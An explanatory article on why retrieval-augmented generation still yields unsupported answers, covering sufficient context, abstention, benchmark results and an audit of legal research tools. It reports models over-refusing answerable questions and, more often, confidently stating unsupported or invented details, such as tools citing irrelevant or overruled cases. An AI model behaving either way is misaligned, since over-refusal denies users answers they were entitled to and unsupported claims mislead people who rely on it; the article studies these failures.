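# Why retrieval-augmented generation still produces unsupported answers, and how models are trained to abstain

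## What retrieval supplies and what counts as a grounded answer

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and putting them in a language model's prompt with the question. Organizations use RAG for material that is not in any public model's training data, such as medical records or internal customer-service documents, and for facts that change after training ends.

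The passages in the prompt are the *context*. An answer is *grounded* if the context supports every claim in it. Otherwise it is *unsupported*, even if every claim is true. RAG systems sometimes produce unsupported answers from good passages, and often do so when the passages lack the fact needed to answer the question. The usual remedy for missing facts is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or replying that the context does not contain the answer.

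### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = ∏ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts a model's numerical weights until the text of a very large corpus becomes probable. This also encodes many facts in the weights, so a model can answer where the Louvre is without any documents, an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). What a model can state from its weights alone is its *parametric knowledge*. This knowledge stops growing when training stops, and it includes no record of where a fact came from.

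A model trained only to predict text is a *base model*. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) describes the two further stages that usually turn a base model into an *instruction-tuned model*. Developers first train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. They then shift its outputs toward those that people prefer, typically using a reward score with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Most RAG systems use instruction-tuned models, which also come with a chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers that separates instructions and user text from the model's replies.

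### From question to answer

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) includes the question "When was Parasite's director born?" It is a useful example because answering it takes more than one fact. A basic RAG system handles it as follows.

1. Before any question arrives, the system splits its documents into short passages, for instance of about 100 tokens each.
2. An encoder, a smaller neural network, turns each passage into an embedding: a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system stores these.
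3. When the question comes in, an encoder turns it into an embedding too. The system scores each stored passage by the dot product of the two lists. (Older methods score passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight.)
4. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, where k is a number the designer sets.
5. It builds a prompt from those passages, an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question," and the question itself.
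6. The model generates an answer, token by token.

If the search goes well, it returns one passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director of *Parasite* and another that gives 1969 as his year of birth. The answer follows from the two together.

Jurafsky and Martin write the last step in almost the same form as ordinary text generation. With R(q) for the passages retrieved for question q, the probability of an answer x₁, …, xₙ is

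p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | R(q); instruction; q; x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Retrieval changes only the text the model conditions on. The retrieved passages make some continuations more likely and others less likely, but they don't restrict the model to their contents or switch off its parametric knowledge. A RAG answer can therefore mix information from both sources, and its wording may not show which part came from which.

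Semantic search does not signal when the answer is missing from the collection. Chen and colleagues compare it with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page. A semantic search still returns the k passages closest in subject to the question. A passage about an award that *Parasite* won in 2019 could easily be among them. Such a *near-miss passage* is on the topic of the question but lacks the fact needed to answer it. More elaborate systems let the model decide when to search and in which collection, but at every turn it must still choose whether to answer or search further.

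Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and the original design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Models that rely on their weights alone cannot easily revise what they have stored, give little insight into where a prediction came from, and make things up. To fix these faults, Lewis and colleagues joined a 400-million-parameter text generator to an index of 21 million 100-word Wikipedia passages, and trained the generator together with the question encoder. The basic form in common use today skips that joint training and gives the retrieved passages to a ready-made model.

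"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" (Lewis et al., 2020) showed that replacing a system's documents can update its answers without retraining. The test covered 82 positions of world leadership that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a Wikipedia index from each date. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the indexes swapped, it scored 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

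Lewis and colleagues also reported that on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, their system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer. They counted this as an advantage, since a system that can only copy answers out of documents would have scored zero. Some of the correct answers may have drawn on clues in the passages, but any that came from parametric knowledge were unsupported, which is a fault in a system that has to keep to its sources.

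### Truth and support

The word "hallucination" covers two failures. Jurafsky and Martin define it as a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world. Summarization researchers often use it to mean a departure from the supplied text instead. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates "factuality" from "faithfulness" hallucinations and notes that several overlapping schemes remain in use. It is simpler to ask separately whether a claim is true and whether the context supports it, since all four combinations of answers occur.

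| | The context supports the claim | The context does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The passages name Bong and give his birth year; the answer is 1969. | The birth-year passage is missing; the model answers 1969 from parametric knowledge. |
| **False** | A misprint in the birth-year passage reads 1959; the answer is 1959. | The birth-year passage is missing; the model answers 1972. |

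People disagree about answers that are true but unsupported. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls such an answer a "factual hallucination" and notes that it could improve a summary. But to a user who has to check the answer, 1969 and 1972 in the right-hand column look the same, because no passage is relevant to either.

How often such additions are true depends on the model. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), over 90% of the material summarizers added from outside the source was wrong, but models that started from pretrained weights had the highest share of true additions. Those systems are now very old. Additions from models with more parametric knowledge should be true more often, which makes them less harmful on average but harder to spot.

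The same paper distinguishes distortions of the source from additions to it, both of which make an answer unsupported. A birth year of 1970 contradicts a passage that gives 1969, while a birth year that no passage mentions goes beyond the context.

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether answers were judged for support or for truth. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines both criteria formally. By the support criterion, an answer fails if it contains any claim c that the reference text R does not establish (R ⊭ c). By the truth criterion, it fails only if R contradicts some claim (R ⊨ ¬c) or if some specific, checkable claim is false. People labeled 900 model answers for factual correctness, and language models judged the same answers under a prompt for each criterion. On 300 of the answers, GPT-5.4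 wrongly flagged 110 under the support prompt and 20 under the truth prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 went only from 27 to 17, so the two models evidently applied the same support prompt differently. The references were short model answers from quiz-style datasets, where adding correct details does no harm. Valjakka and colleagues accept that support is often the right criterion for RAG.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test that people can apply to decide whether a passage supports a statement. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". The statement need not appear in the passage word for word. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 25, 1943, and the release of his first solo album as November 1968 supports the claim that he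 was 25 when it came out, because a reader can work out his age from the dates.

Another of their examples is harder to judge. A passage lists the running times of three films, and the claim gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The arithmetic is easy, but the reader has to know already that these three films make up the trilogy. Every judgment of support relies on some background knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the test and treat the quality of the source as a separate matter.

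The test also identifies *opinionated answers*, which add a verdict, recommendation or slant missing from the context. If a model adds that *Parasite* is Bong's finest film, the answer fails because that judgment isn't in any passage, whether or not it is true.

### Sufficient context

Groundedness is a property of an answer, but deciding whether a system should have answered at all requires a property of the question and passages alone. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines such a property. A question Q and a context C have *sufficient context* if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C. "Plausible" here means that A′ could be an answer to Q, so a question about a person's birthplace calls for a location.

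Entailment, the older test, checks whether a given answer A to question Q follows from the context C, whereas sufficiency requires only that C support some answer to Q. If C entails A, it is sufficient, but it can be sufficient without entailing A. For example, when two people share a name, the answer key may refer to one while the context describes the other, so the context supports a different answer from the one in the key.

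For the same reason, a sufficient context may contain a wrong answer, so the misprinted passage that gives 1959 is sufficient context for the question about Bong. Joren and colleagues want to use the label while a system is running, when nobody has the correct answer, and they want their findings to hold up even when the answer key is wrong.

The definition alone is looser than intended, and the remarks on hard cases narrow it. The first remark allows an answer to combine several facts, but the context must supply every fact needed to connect them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not show where Bob was born. The context would show this if it added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

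Either the question or the context can be ambiguous. If someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the passages describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, the context is sufficient because it answers the question for whichever Mia was meant. A careful answer would give both. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, a context that says only "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if it added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. France was a plausible answer even without that detail, so the context has to single the answer out, not just make it plausible in the everyday sense. Joren and colleagues therefore class incomplete, inconclusive and contradictory contexts as insufficient.

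### What an ideal system would do

In their account, a model should ideally answer correctly when the context allows it and otherwise abstain or ask for more information. With both *Parasite* passages in the prompt, it should answer 1969. Abstaining here would be the opposite error, *over-refusal*, in which a system declines to answer even though the context is sufficient.

Without the birth-year passage, the best reply is that the passages name Bong Joon-ho as the director but do not give his date of birth. That reply is grounded and still of some use. Models often answer anyway. If a model answers 1969, a test that checks only correctness will give it credit for something the passages did not supply. A lucky guess can also get credit, and Joren and colleagues point out that a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

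Replacing the missing passage with the one about the 2019 award doesn't change the correct behavior, but it makes a mistake easier. The context again holds two passages about the film, and it now includes a year, though not the kind the question asks for. In another variant, Chen and colleagues keep both original passages and change "when" to "where" in the question. The passages are as relevant as before but no longer sufficient. They argue that sufficiency depends on the question and the passages, not on the model that reads them.

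Suppose instead that only the birth-year passage remains. It gives Bong's birth year but doesn't connect him to *Parasite*. The context is insufficient under the rule about missing links, so a strict system would abstain. But Joren and colleagues also describe the ideal as answering when the context is enough "combined with the model's parametric knowledge", and a model that knows who directed the film could answer. Designers must decide how far to let a model fill such gaps from its own knowledge.

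If the only passage that gives the birth year misprints it as 1959, the context is sufficient but the grounded answer is false. A system that relies only on its passages can do little better than answer 1959 and cite the passage, so that a reader can trace the error. If the search also finds a passage with the correct year, the two passages contradict each other and the context becomes insufficient, even though it now contains the right answer. The system should then report both years and the source of each, unless something in the passages shows which is right.

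## Unsupported answers when the passages are missing something or wrong

Many unsupported answers begin with a problem with the retrieved passages. The collection may not contain the answer, the search may miss it, or the passages may be out of date or false. A basic RAG system has no separate check for these problems, so the model must detect them as it writes.

Legal research offers good examples because lawyers hope to see a confident answer with a citation. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) audited three commercial legal research tools and compared many of the answers with their source documents.

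### How the evidence fails

Sometimes no document in the collection can answer the question. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research assistant from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case, with its citation and date. A different judge wrote that decision, and it was hardly notable, since only one unrelated case had ever cited it. The search probably retrieved it because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times. The answer also contradicted itself by mentioning a decision by a "Judge Ellis" in its description of the case. An empty search result would have made it easy to reply correctly, but a system that always returns k passages never returns an empty result.

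When a retrieved passage is close to the topic but wrong for the question, errors in the answer are harder to spot at a glance. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. In another test, a bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, so the tool needed to do some legal analysis before it searched.

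A multi-step question can fail because the passages lack a fact needed for one step. Joren and colleagues give this example: "Claudine's Return starred the actress who played which role on 'Married...with Children'?" The passages listed the film's actresses but not their television roles. Whether the model knows the role or guesses it, the answer reads as if the passages supported every step. In *SoK*, a survey of systems that search repeatedly, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) attribute such gaps to searching only once. The document that connects the steps may have little in common with the question's wording, so a single search misses it.

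When sources conflict, an answer may present a settled question as open. Asked what employees must prove when they suffer retaliation for taking medical leave, Lexis+ AI replied that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had not settled the question, and it cited cases on both sides. But the newest case it cited was controlling, and the others were older rulings from lower courts. An answer may also present an overruled decision as current law. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, gave the ruling of a small panel of judges as a different appeals court's position, although a larger panel of that court had overruled it.

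Outdated passages are worse for the reader, because checking the citation may not reveal the error. In one answer about abortion law, Lexis+ AI relied on a case that was still good law but described a standard the Supreme Court had since overturned. A reader who opened the citation would have found a real decision that appeared to support the answer.

Westlaw's tool sometimes left out the citation. For example, it stated an exception to a legal rule in wording that appeared only in a Missouri case, which the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes its answer first, then adds citations, leaving out cases flagged with a warning. If so, readers saw the claim without the warning about the case it came from.

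A passage that was never true has much the same effect. Researchers sometimes plant wrong passages to study this, but when they evaluate general-purpose RAG, they often assume that every document is true and applicable.

Abstention can prevent errors caused by missing facts, but a single outdated or false passage can still count as sufficient context. To guard against this, developers have to maintain the collection and give the model dates and other details that show which source takes precedence.

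### How 2024 models handled insufficient context

Joren and colleagues measured how much these gaps matter by sorting questions according to whether their context was sufficient. They used three datasets:

- FreshQA has questions whose answers change over time, with web pages that people chose to support the answers. Joren and colleagues used 452 of them.
- Musique chains two to four simple questions into one and supplies 20 passages for each. They sampled 500 questions.
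- HotpotQA has questions about Wikipedia articles. They sampled 500 and retrieved five passages for each.

Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled each context as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of a separate set of 115 examples. A language model then compared each answer with the answer key and marked it correct, wrong or an abstention.

The context was sufficient to answer 77.4% of the FreshQA questions, 44.6% of the Musique questions and about 44% of the HotpotQA questions. The Musique figure is surprising, since the dataset comes with its own passages and the sample included only questions that are supposed to be answerable. Anyone who uses Musique to test how well a model reads will blame the model for some errors caused by insufficient passages.

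The percentages of correct answers were as follows, with sufficient context first and insufficient context second.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

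Sufficient context helped every model on every dataset. But the three larger models answered between a third and three-fifths of the questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to parametric knowledge. GPT-4o, for example, got 48% of the HotpotQA questions right with no passages. Lucky guesses and labeling mistakes account for some of the rest. Apart from the labeling mistakes, these answers are correct but unsupported.

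The full split into three outcomes is available for the 115 human-labeled examples, which were deliberately difficult. Of these, 63 had sufficient context. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
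| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

With insufficient context, every model abstained at least half the time. This is better than the paper's abstract suggests, since it describes large models as often giving wrong answers instead of abstaining. The sample is small, though, so a single question changes a percentage by nearly two points. Claude's results also show why each model needs separate error rates for sufficient and insufficient context. Claude was wrong least often when the context was sufficient, partly because it refused more questions that it could have answered, but with insufficient context it was wrong more than twice as often as GPT-4o.

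### Fewer abstentions with passages than without

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

The paper does not identify the dataset behind each of these figures, but most can be traced. A caption lists Gemini's 100% as a FreshQA result. Claude's 84.1% must also come from FreshQA, because it equals 380 of 452 questions and no whole number out of 500 gives that percentage. GPT-4o's figures fit only HotpotQA.

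The lower figures for Claude and Gemini seem to cover only the FreshQA questions with insufficient context. Claude's 52% abstention rate cannot apply to all the FreshQA questions, because Claude answered about 64% of them correctly when given passages. But 52% does match 53 of the 102 questions with insufficient context, and Gemini's 18.6% matches 19 of the 102.

If that is right, Gemini's results with and without passages can be compared fairly. Without passages, it abstained on every FreshQA question, including those 102. With insufficient passages, it abstained on 19% of the 102, answered 41% correctly and got 40% wrong. The passages turned abstentions into errors about as often as into correct answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. FreshQA is also an extreme case, since a model without current information has good reason to decline questions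 about things that change.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a blog post by Rashtchian and Juan (2025), who co-wrote the paper, reports a steeper rise in errors. Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. These figures don't show that poor passages made the model six times as error-prone, because they cover different questions. The first includes every question in the dataset, while the second includes only those with insufficient context, which may well be harder. The 66.1% matches only the results for the Musique dataset, where it equals 183 of 277 questions. Gemma was also by far the weakest model on that dataset, with only 23% correct even when the context was sufficient, so the figure is a poor guide to RAG systems in general.

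Joren and colleagues suggest that context of any kind makes a model more confident. That is plausible, but these comparisons do not isolate the cause. An instruction to answer from the passages might have a similar effect, because it implies that the answer is there.

All these models came out between May and August 2024, and their developers have since replaced them, so a builder should measure the percentages again on whichever model is in use. The builder should run the same questions with and without passages, and report all three outcomes separately for sufficient and insufficient context.

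### An audit of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three finished products, Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and compared them with GPT-4 working without retrieval. The products' makers had made strong claims about them. LexisNexis, for example, had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

The team wrote or adapted 162 queries and took another 40 word for word from existing collections. They registered all 202 publicly before the evaluation so that nobody could select questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, 70 concerned law that varies between jurisdictions or has changed, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 rested on a false premise.

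People with legal training graded the answers. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. These rules are stricter than a groundedness test on an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled case, which they count as a hallucination, and more lenient on a true claim with no source, which they count as incomplete. A fourth person graded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with them on 85.4%.

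| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the queries, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The products that used retrieval hallucinated less, though they also differed from GPT-4 in other ways.

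Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it left so many queries without a complete answer. When it did answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Westlaw's hallucination rate may be partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and so contained more claims that could be wrong.

The causes differed too. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, which often occurred even when relevant documents had been retrieved, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw. A hallucination could have more than one cause, and Magesh and colleagues had to infer the causes from lists of retrieved documents because they could not see which text the model received.

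Thomson Reuters objected to the study from the start. The first version, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because the company had refused three requests for access. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a spokesperson said that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into primary law, such as statutes and court decisions, and that the Westlaw tool was the right one for it. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) criticized the researchers for challenging an executive's claim that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" without acknowledging that he was talking about the product they had not tested.

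These criticisms of the first version were fair. Thomson Reuters then granted access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as the product it was supposed to outperform, but also answered far more of the questions.

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, responded that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", as Artificial Lawyer reported in *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The two results may be compatible, because Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose and do not present 33% as the error rate in everyday use, which only the vendors can measure. But outsiders cannot assess the 90% figure without the questions and the grading rules. Magesh and colleagues released a random half of their data and held back the rest so that future models could not memorize it.

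After the tests, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool with a more careful promise: "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The answer about Judge Wilgarten would meet that standard, because the case it linked to exists. The audit's rates are for products from the spring of 2024, not the newer version, but they show that adding retrieval had not eliminated hallucinations, although some of the marketing implied it had.

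### Errors that build up over repeated searches

Some newer systems search several times before answering. Mishra and colleagues describe them as a loop around a working memory M, which starts with the user's question. At each step t, the model chooses whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop. A search adds passages to the memory, and a reasoning step adds the model's own conclusion c:

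Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {cₜ}

When the model stops at step T, it writes the answer from everything in M_T. Searching in steps can supply a missing intermediate fact. For example, to find the birth year of *Parasite*'s director, the system can look up the director first and then search for Bong Joon-ho's date of birth.

The same loop can carry a mistake forward, because the memory holds the model's conclusions alongside the retrieved passages. Suppose the first search finds only a passage about an award ceremony, and the model wrongly concludes that the person who accepted the award directed the film. The next search may return a reliable biography of that person. The final answer then cites an accurate passage for the date, so checking that citation doesn't reveal the earlier, unsupported conclusion about who directed the film.

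Small risks of error can add up quickly over several steps. If each of n steps is right with probability p, the steps are independent and nothing corrects an error, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ. Five steps at 95% each give about 77%. Real steps are not independent, because one bad conclusion can spoil every later search, but a later passage can also expose it. Mishra and colleagues list the compounding of hallucinations among the severe risks of these systems. They explain how it happens, but the actual rate will depend on how often a system catches its own mistakes.

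The decision to stop searching matters as much as any single search. Nothing in the loop requires the memory to contain sufficient context before the system stops, so it can search many times and still answer without the information it needs. To abstain correctly, the system has to check that the retrieved passages support every step of its reasoning, including its intermediate conclusions.

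## Unsupported and opinionated answers when the passages are good

Good passages make errors rarer, but every model that Joren and colleagues tested gave some wrong answers even with sufficient context. Unsupported answers were probably more common than wrong ones, because checking an answer against a key does not reveal an invented detail or an opinion added to a correct answer.

### How stored knowledge enters an answer

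Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and every layer adds to it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the feed-forward network)

Attention heads gather information from earlier tokens, including the passages, the question and whatever the model has already written. Feed-forward networks process one token at a time, and researchers think they hold much of the model's parametric knowledge. After the last layer, the model turns the combined result into a probability for every possible next token.

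Suppose a passage gives 1969 as Bong Joon-ho's birth year, but the model's weights favor 1972. The model adds both contributions into one sum, which does not record where each part came from. Nothing in this design makes the model check a claim against the context before writing it. Training can increase the passage's influence, but the contribution from the weights still competes with it.

### When the weights contradict the passage

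In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created such conflicts by replacing the answer to a question in a passage with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the country fought in World War I, the model still answered Germany.

They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If pₒ is the share of replies that repeat the original answer and pₛ the share that give the substitute, the memorization ratio is

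M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

The models were versions of T5, an early text generator. One trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. On questions like those in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. It was also higher for models whose training passages had often lacked the answer, presumably because those models had learned to rely less on passages.

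Many replies matched neither answer. For example, when the passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", the model translated the name as "the oiled bird". Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such replies and found that the model had made up nearly half of them.

Later work suggested that models rely less on memorized answers than they had seemed to. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models rarely fell back on those answers when the search reliably returned passages containing the answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, questioned the substitution method. If someone edits a passage to make London the capital of the USA, the rest of the text still mentions the Washington Monument, which gives a model some evidence that the passage is unreliable.

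Xie and colleagues asked eight models questions without passages and had each model write out the background to its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a coherent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers removed passages that did not support the answers they were written for, and questions that the model did not answer consistently. They then gave the model the remaining passages and had it choose one of the two answers or "uncertain".

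The models still resisted passages with a swapped name, but they usually accepted coherent ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, GPT-4's memorization ratio was only 9% when it was given two passages against its original answer and none supporting it. The ratio was 65% with one passage on each side, and 50% with one supporting passage and two against.

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The term fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, whose ratio with one passage on each side was 43%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Llama-2-7B was mainly sensitive to the order of the passages. It kept its original answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

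The models are from 2023, so the percentages are out of date. A single clear passage will usually override the model's memory. The risk is greater when a search returns both a current page and an old one that agrees with what the model learned in training.

### Misjoined facts and added details

Planted conflicts are weak evidence of how often models depart from ordinary passages. To measure this, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses from six models for *RAGTruth* and had people mark every unsupported stretch of text. The models answered everyday questions from three web passages each, wrote overviews of local businesses from structured data and customer reviews, and summarized news articles. Two people labeled each response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained an unsupported claim, but only 78.8% of the time on the exact stretches.

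The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one unsupported claim, worked out from their counts.

| Model | Questions | Business overviews | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 26 | 6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32 | 84 | 22 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 95 | 31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 86 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 93 | 65 |

Some of the questions may have come with insufficient passages. The overviews and summaries are a better test, since the model always had enough material to write them. Larger Llama models did better on questions and summaries, so the link between size and memorization in T5 does not mean that larger models are generally less faithful.

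The format of the data can also matter a lot. In the overviews, more than half of GPT-4's unsupported claims came from blank fields, which it treated as "no". For example, if the data did not state whether a restaurant took reservations, GPT-4 might write that it did not take them.

Some errors combine separate facts from a source into a claim that the source does not support. According to one passage, 3D ultrasounds work best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. The model wrote that the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32. According to another source, a couple divorced in 1968, and the woman next met her former husband's surviving bandmates at a premiere in 2006. The model wrote that the couple had reconciled and attended the premiere together.

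Better search cannot fix these mistakes, or many of the reasoning errors in the legal research audit, because the right passage is already in the prompt.

Unsupported additions were more common than contradictions in RAGTruth, especially in answers to questions. For example, a customer praised a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and the model added that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Another response listed "takeout and delivery" when the data field confirmed only takeout. A third said a recipe called for cooked onions, though the recipe didn't say they were cooked.

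Such details are easy to explain as next-token prediction. Once a model has written that a happy hour is "available daily from", the most likely continuation is a time, whether or not the passages contain one. The model could have ended the sentence earlier, but restaurant descriptions often give the hours.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, offer some evidence for this. They traced each fragment of a response back through the model to the earlier text that contributed most to it. Compared with supported fragments, unsupported ones depended more on what the model had already written and less on the context. This would also help explain why unsupported claims in RAGTruth's answers and summaries cluster toward the end. Another possible explanation is that the model has run out of relevant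 material by then.

Niu and colleagues labeled additions as unsupported even if they might be true. By their counts, such additions made up about 29% of the unsupported stretches of text in answers to questions. A developer who permits true additions would therefore get a lower error rate for the same answers, but most of the marked text would still be a problem.

### Verdicts, advice and slant

Opinions fall mainly into one of RAGTruth's four categories, "subtle introduction of baseless information", which covers inferred details, insights and sentiments, including subjective assumptions. Models added these even though the prompt asked for an "objective overview" based only on the data. But the category also includes factual details such as the cooked onions, and Niu and colleagues do not count opinions separately, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often models add opinions.

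The happy-hour example shows how a model can give an opinionated answer from a good source. A customer had called the happy hour amazing, and the overview could fairly have reported that. Instead, it called the happy hour "one of the standout features" of the restaurant, which presented one person's praise as a general verdict. The automatic detectors that Niu and colleagues tested missed subtle errors like this more often than obvious ones.

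Users sometimes ask outright for a verdict. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, asked GPT-5.2 ten times who the best Twitch streamers were, each time with the same six web pages, and got ten different answers. All ten named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie. Several of the pages covered the most followed, most watched or most subscribed streamers, but none of these measures determines who is best.

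The experiment shows that the pages left the choice open and the model chose by chance. It does not show that the model invented anything, because every name in those answers may have come from a page. A grounded answer would give the rankings and explain what each one measures. If the user asks for a recommendation and no passage contains one, the system should say so.

A model can also slant an answer through its choice of sources. Druck and Smith had models turn their own answers into web articles, then added those articles to the passages for the same question. The models cited their own articles more often than the original pages, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality. As more of these articles entered the pool, the answers became less varied, and in 79.6% of 1,528 simulations the model ended up giving essentially the same response every time. Each claim in such an answer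 can have a citation, even though the selection of sources reflects the model's earlier choices more than the range of views in the original pages.

This preference may also have affected the experiment by Xie and colleagues. In the test of GPT-4, GPT-4 had written the passage supporting its original answer, and ChatGPT had written the passage against it. In the test of ChatGPT, ChatGPT had written both passages, and it showed no preference for its original answer.

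Instruction tuning could encourage opinions too. If the people rating a model's responses favor helpful recommendations, the model will learn to offer them, and the ratings may not depend on whether any passage supports them.

### What researchers find inside the model

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to separate the contributions of context and parametric knowledge inside Llama-2-7B, using its responses in RAGTruth. They calculated two scores for each token of a response:

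- The *external context score* belongs to an attention head. It takes the 10% of context tokens to which the head gives the most weight and measures how similar their average hidden state is to that of the new token.
- The *parametric knowledge score* belongs to a feed-forward network. It measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when that network adds its output.

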